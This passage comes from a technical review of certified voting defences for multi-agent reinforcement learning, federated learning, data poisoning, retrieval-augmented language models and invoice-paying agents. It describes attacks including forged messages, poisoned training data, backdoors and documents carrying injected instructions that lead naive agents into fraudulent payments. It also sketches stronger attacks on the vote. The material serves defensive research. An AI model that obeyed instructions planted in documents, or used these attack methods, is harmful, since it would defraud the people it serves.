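Yu and colleagues do not state which k they used. At p = 0.3, the value they used to test ADMAC's components, an agent would have received more forgeries than AME's limit allows at about a third of the steps with k = 1 and at three quarters with k = 2. AME's results under heavy attack therefore don't contradict its certificates. Its results without an attack are a more serious criticism, because the limit on forgeries has no bearing on them.

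Adversarial training failed for Sun and colleagues, but Yu and colleagues call it relatively reliable, and the difference is hard to explain. In Yu and colleagues' games, it needed fewer steps than TARMAC under strong attacks and only slightly more when nobody attacked. Smaller teams may be easier to train this way, as Sun and colleagues' explanation implies. The attacks also differed. Three of Yu and colleagues' four attacks altered the true message, so some of its information may have survived, whereas Sun and colleagues' learned attacker always wrote a new message.

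ADMAC had the best overall results, but Yu and colleagues, who developed it, also chose the games, trained the rival methods and selected the attacks. Sun and colleagues did the same for AME. Each team had good reason to tune its own method more carefully than the others. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust when messages carry unique information, because an agent then finds it hard to judge them. They also tested a version with a perfect judge of reliability, which nobody could build in practice. That version was the most robust, and the real ADMAC came closer to its robustness where it judged messages more accurately.

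### How strong the attackers were

Sun and colleagues describe their learned attack as a worst case because, in theory, the most damaging attack is the solution to a reinforcement learning problem. In practice, the attacker had two million steps to find a solution and chose its messages using only the hacked teammate's observations. They call it a white-box attacker because it knows the victim's reward, but it did not directly use the victim's network.

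Voting also makes learning harder for such an attacker. If its forgeries change five of the 28 votes and the same action still wins, the victim's reward doesn't change and the attacker learns nothing. An undefended victim reacts to smaller changes, which gives the attacker more to learn from. Part of AME's advantage may therefore come from attackers being harder to train against a vote, so damaging forgeries could exist that the trained attackers didn't find.

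A stronger test would give the attacker a copy of the base policy. In FoodCollector, an attacker with two forgeries has 16 numbers to choose, and it could run the network on all 28 pairs to see how each choice would change the vote. It could look for the unpopular benign action that does the most harm, then write forgeries that make that action win. These runs take little compute, so an attacker could repeat the search at every step of an episode. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report such an attack on the vote.

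The attacker could also choose different senders at each step and so fill a FoodCollector agent's list of stored messages with forgeries. Sun and colleagues appear to keep the same senders hacked for the whole episode. Standen and colleagues' results with carefully chosen messages are another reason to test this attack.

Sun and colleagues tested teams of nine or ten agents, and Yu and colleagues tested teams of five. Neither tested a team of 30 or more, where designers would have to sample the subsets or arrange them in groups.

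### Rewards without certificates

Neither paper reports how often the vote check passed, and reward under attack can't replace that figure. An agent with D = 1 casts a single vote, which can never exceed the 13 contaminated pairs, so the check fails at every step. Sun and colleagues nevertheless found that this agent earned much more than an undefended one. Conversely, an attacker might steer a certified vote towards a poor benign action, and the agent would lose reward even though every check passed.

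The pass rate would be easy to record, since the agent already counts the votes at every step. It would need to be reported with the size of the benign action set, because a 90% pass rate would be a strong result with two benign actions per step but would mean very little with eight of the nine moves in the benign set.

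## Voting over subsets of clients, documents and language-model agents

AME's proofs need little from the game beyond a list of inputs, a limit on how many of them the attacker controls, and votes that each depend on a known few of the inputs. Researchers have used the same counting argument to protect shared models, training data and language models that read documents. Most of these tasks have one right answer, so the certificates usually guarantee an unchanged or correct output, not just a benign one.

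### Clients that train a shared model

In ordinary federated learning, a server averages the changes that each client device makes to the shared model, so one hostile client can control the average by sending any changes it likes. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021), published two years before AME, proposes replacing the single shared model with a vote among many models, each trained on k randomly chosen clients. Its certificate uses the lead condition from image classification, with clients in place of pixels.

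In a test with handwritten digits, they spread the training images over 1,000 clients and trained 500 models on ten clients each. At least one of 20 hostile clients appears in about 18% of all possible subsets of ten, so a label's lead over the runner-up must exceed about 37 percentage points to be certified. The vote gave 88% of test images a correct label that no attack by 20 clients could change. This share fell to zero at 61 hostile clients, partly because only 500 subsets were sampled. By their formula, 500 models are too few to certify any label against 61 hostile clients even if all the models agree, whereas a unanimous vote over every possible subset could tolerate 66.

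A second test used smartphone sensor data from 30 people to recognise activities such as walking. It trained a model on each of the 435 possible pairs of people, so it needed no sampling. The certified accuracy reached zero with nine hostile people, when only 210 of the pairs, fewer than half, were clean.

Most of the extra work is in training, because the server needs 500 models instead of one, and each client helps train five of them on average. AME avoids this extra work because its single network takes messages as inputs at run time, while a client's data affects a model only through training.

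Disjoint groups tolerated more hostile clients. With FLCert, the later version of this method, Cao and colleagues certified 81% of the digit images against 100 hostile clients out of 1,000, using 500 groups.

A certificate that covers only a limited number of corrupted training examples would not have helped here, because a hostile client can corrupt all of its own examples at once. The designer has to count the units an attacker can take over completely, which are clients here and messages in AME.

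### Training examples

In data poisoning, an attacker can add or remove individual training examples, so a defence should count changes by example. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into disjoint partitions, trains a network on each and takes the most common label. A fixed calculation on an example's content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, determines its partition. Adding or removing one example therefore changes at most one vote, and the label stays the same after any number of such changes up to about half its lead in votes. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different partition.

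The median certificate in the table counts added or removed training images instead of altered pixels.

| Images | Partitions | Images per partition | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

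On MNIST, networks trained on only 20 digits each were wrong half the time, but their errors were spread over different labels and the vote was still right on 93% of images. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, using more partitions made both the accuracy and the certificate worse.

Training takes little extra compute, because each image trains only one network. Training all 1,200 MNIST networks would take about six and a half hours on a single graphics card. But the defence then has to run all 1,200 to label one image.

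If the attacker can change only the labels, every network can safely learn from all the images without their labels. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, this raised the median certificate to 392 changed labels, with 89% accuracy. AME likewise gives every voter the agent's own observations.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example in several voters, just as overlapping windows would use each message several times. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantees also cover backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, as long as the attacker can plant them only by poisoning the training data.

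### Votes on generated text

A language model writes text one token, or word piece, at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have models trained on separate partitions of the data vote on each token before any of them continues. If poisoned data changes the third token, all later votes are based on a different text. But the first token to change is chosen when all the tokens before it are unchanged, so the whole passage is at least as safe as its least safe token.

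They distinguish stability, which means the text does not change at all, from validity, which means the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful text. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a refusal, with nine votes for "Sorry", eight for "Unfortunately" and three for "I". One poisoned example could change the winner, but an attacker who wants "Sure", which has no votes, must corrupt at least six models. Like AME's benign action set, validity allows harmless changes.

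In tests with 20 partitions of human preference data, the basic stability certificate covered about the first six tokens on average against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. The validity certificate covered 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example and eight or nine tokens against nine. Certifying many replies jointly raised coverage against nine poisoned examples to more than 21 tokens, because one poisoned data set then had to corrupt every reply. Ghitu and Wicker reason that an attack on a conversation fails unless the harmful answer also survives a follow-up question. That standard is generous to the defence, since a user may act on the first answer.

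They also certified an agent's choice of software tools. They split 50,000 training examples among 500 models, and for the median request an attacker would have to poison 249 examples to make the agent call a different valid tool. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for a model without the extra training. Running the models in turn on one graphics card took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3.

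Parallel hardware can remove most of that delay. The models can also each write a whole phrase and vote once, instead of waiting after every token. But over long phrases the models word their answers slightly differently, so the votes split among the different wordings.

### Retrieved documents

Many systems have a language model answer questions using documents, such as web pages from a search. An attacker who gets one page into the results may be able to dictate the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, have the model answer the question from each document separately and then combine the answers. This is AME's vote with k = 1, and the certificate is a lower bound on the quality of the final answer.

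For multiple-choice questions, they used an ordinary majority vote. With one of ten documents corrupted, the answer was provably correct for 69% to 71% of questions, depending on the model. Accuracy without an attack was 78% to 81%.

Free-text answers are harder to count. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer, but a program that compares them letter by letter counts two candidates with one vote each. Xiang and colleagues offer two solutions:

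- **Keywords.** A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. The language model then writes a final answer from the frequent keywords alone, without seeing the documents again.
- **Token probabilities.** At each step, the method adds up the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token when it reads each document. A corrupted document can change a token's total by at most 1. If the two leading tokens are too close, the model uses the token it would have written with no documents.

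The second method resembles an AME agent that falls back on its own observations when the vote check fails. Certifying the keyword method takes more work. Some keywords are frequent enough to survive any attack and others are too rare to pass the threshold, so the attacker controls only those in between. The designer runs the model on every combination of these and takes the worst answer. This requires the uncorrupted documents and the correct answer, so it measures the defence on test questions but, unlike AME's vote check, cannot certify an answer in use.

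On short factual questions, the two methods certified 26% to 38% of answers. Their best accuracy without an attack was 71%, slightly above the 69% of an undefended model that read all ten documents together. They reduced the success rate of actual attacks from as high as 97% to at most 15%.

The voters can also answer "I don't know", and those answers don't count. This avoids a weakness of AME, in which pairs of messages without useful information outvote the one teammate who has seen the food. A single informative document can decide the answer, but so can a single forged one if the others contain no useful information. Xiang and colleagues point out that no method can be robust on such a question unless the useful honest documents outnumber the corrupted ones.

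The defence took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary answer, rather than ten times as long, because each run reads one document instead of ten. The slowdown was greatest when the prompt included several worked examples, which the model had to read again with every document.

### A payment assembled from five documents

An agent that pays invoices must determine the payee, amount and account from documents that an outsider may have altered. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads each document separately. If up to C of the n documents may be corrupt, the agent accepts a value only if at least n − C documents support it and no other value has as much support. For example, if one of five documents may be corrupt, at least four must agree.

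This vote guarantees the correct value, which AME's vote is not designed to do. The honest documents all describe the same payment, whereas AME's honest messages may recommend different actions. If the model reads the honest documents correctly, they all give the same payee, and n > 2C ensures that no false value can have as much support.

Pandey and colleagues tested five commercial models in 80 episodes each. In 54 of these, one of the five documents contained an instruction from the attacker, and the other 26 were clean. For comparison, a naive agent read all the documents together and paid whatever it concluded.

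| Model | Fraudulent payments by the naive agent | Fraudulent payments with the certifier | Clean payments the certifier refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 3.8% represents a single episode. In a separate run with only three documents, all three had to agree, and the certifier refused up to 12% of clean payments (four out of 33). It made no fraudulent payments in that run either.

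Zero defence failures in 54 attacks is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 5%, so the proof is stronger evidence, as long as its assumptions hold. The attacks on live models also covered only a few fixed kinds. An attacker that revised its forgeries after each refusal failed in 2,000 simulated cases, but that test did not include a language model.

A vote cannot protect a value that has only one source, and usually a single document states the account number. The certifier therefore also checks that the account belongs to the payee according to the bank and is on a list of approved accounts, and it compares the amount with what the buyer authorised. When Pandey and colleagues removed the account check in a simulation, every attack that substituted a criminal's account succeeded.

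A vote needs at least three independent sources to recover the correct value when one is corrupt, and often there are fewer. Among 450 software packages, 16% seemed to have three separate confirmations of where their code came from, but two of the three always depended on GitHub. One compromised project there could forge both, so no package had three independent confirmations. Of about 71,000 people and organisations under sanctions, only about 15% appeared on the lists of three or more separate authorities.

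An attacker can also defeat a vote by placing the same false text on several websites, because a method that counts documents gives each copy a vote. Pandey and colleagues instead count one vote per party that controls a source, just as federated learning has to count clients rather than examples. This works only if the agent can reliably tell who controls each source.

### Noise instead of votes

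Policy smoothing adds random noise to a single agent's observations. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to teams of language models. The agents try to agree on a number between 0 and 1, such as a position on a line. A hostile agent may misreport its number, but only by a limited amount. Each agent repeats its decision many times with random Gaussian noise added to the numbers, discards the most extreme results and averages the rest.

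The proof sorts the possible decisions into regions. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most likely region stays the same as long as the total change δ to the inputs satisfies

|δ| < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of that region, p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the next most likely one, and Φ has the same meaning as in policy smoothing. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is about 0.13.

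A teammate at 0.2 who claims to be at 0.9 changes the input by 0.7. Covering that change would require σ of about 0.55, even if the agent's decisions stayed equally consistent, and that much noise would hide most differences between numbers from 0 to 1. Hu and colleagues also have each agent question its neighbours repeatedly, which may expose an agent that is making things up, but a deliberate liar can give the same false number every time.

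The theorem also seems to leave a gap, because it covers the decision that most of the noisy runs produce, while the agent acts on their average. If 60% of the runs give 0.2 and 40% give 0.8, the average is 0.44, which no run gave.

Forged text fits the assumption of small changes even worse. Changing one digit of an account number sends the money to someone else, and an attacker who controls an invoice can rewrite all of it. Noise can also only be added to numbers. A designer could add it to a language model's internal numerical representations of words, but that would not limit what an attacker may write.

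### Language models as voters

These proofs, like AME's, need voters that always give the same answer to the same input. Xiang and colleagues therefore have the model choose the most probable token at every step, and Levine and Feizi sort the training examples and fix the random seeds.

Commercial language models can still read the same text differently from one run to the next. In Pandey and colleagues' tests, one vendor's name contained Cyrillic letters, which Claude Haiku 4.5 only sometimes converted to Latin letters. The program that matched the answers treated the two spellings as different payees, so the certifier refused 4% of payments. Opus 4.8 converted the letters every time and never caused a refusal. Such differences can cause payments to be refused but do not reduce safety, because honest documents can produce a fraudulent payment only if several readings contain the same mistake.

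One model reads every document, so it may misread them all in the same way. Pandey and colleagues looked for such shared errors in 654 readings of honest documents for each of six set-ups. No two readings gave the same wrong value, and none gave the attacker's value.

The number of runs needed also limits the size of the subsets. FoodCollector's 28 runs per decision would be expensive if each were a call to a large language model, whereas reading each of eight sources alone takes only eight calls. Xiang and colleagues read each source alone by default, but acknowledge that questions whose answer combines several documents remain a problem. They suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and voting on each.

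Language-model agents often discuss a problem before they answer, and this can make a vote worthless. Suppose five agents each read a different document, and the first shares its conclusion with the others. If its document is forged and the other four adopt its conclusion, all five votes go to the attacker, although only one document was corrupt. In Pandey and colleagues' terms, a single corruption can alter all five votes, but a correct result requires more than twice as many votes as the attacker can alter.

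The agents could instead commit to their answers before they read anyone else's. The count would then be valid for the first round, but the agents would lose whatever they could have learned from each other. If they vote again after the discussion, the second vote has no certificate, even if it is unanimous.
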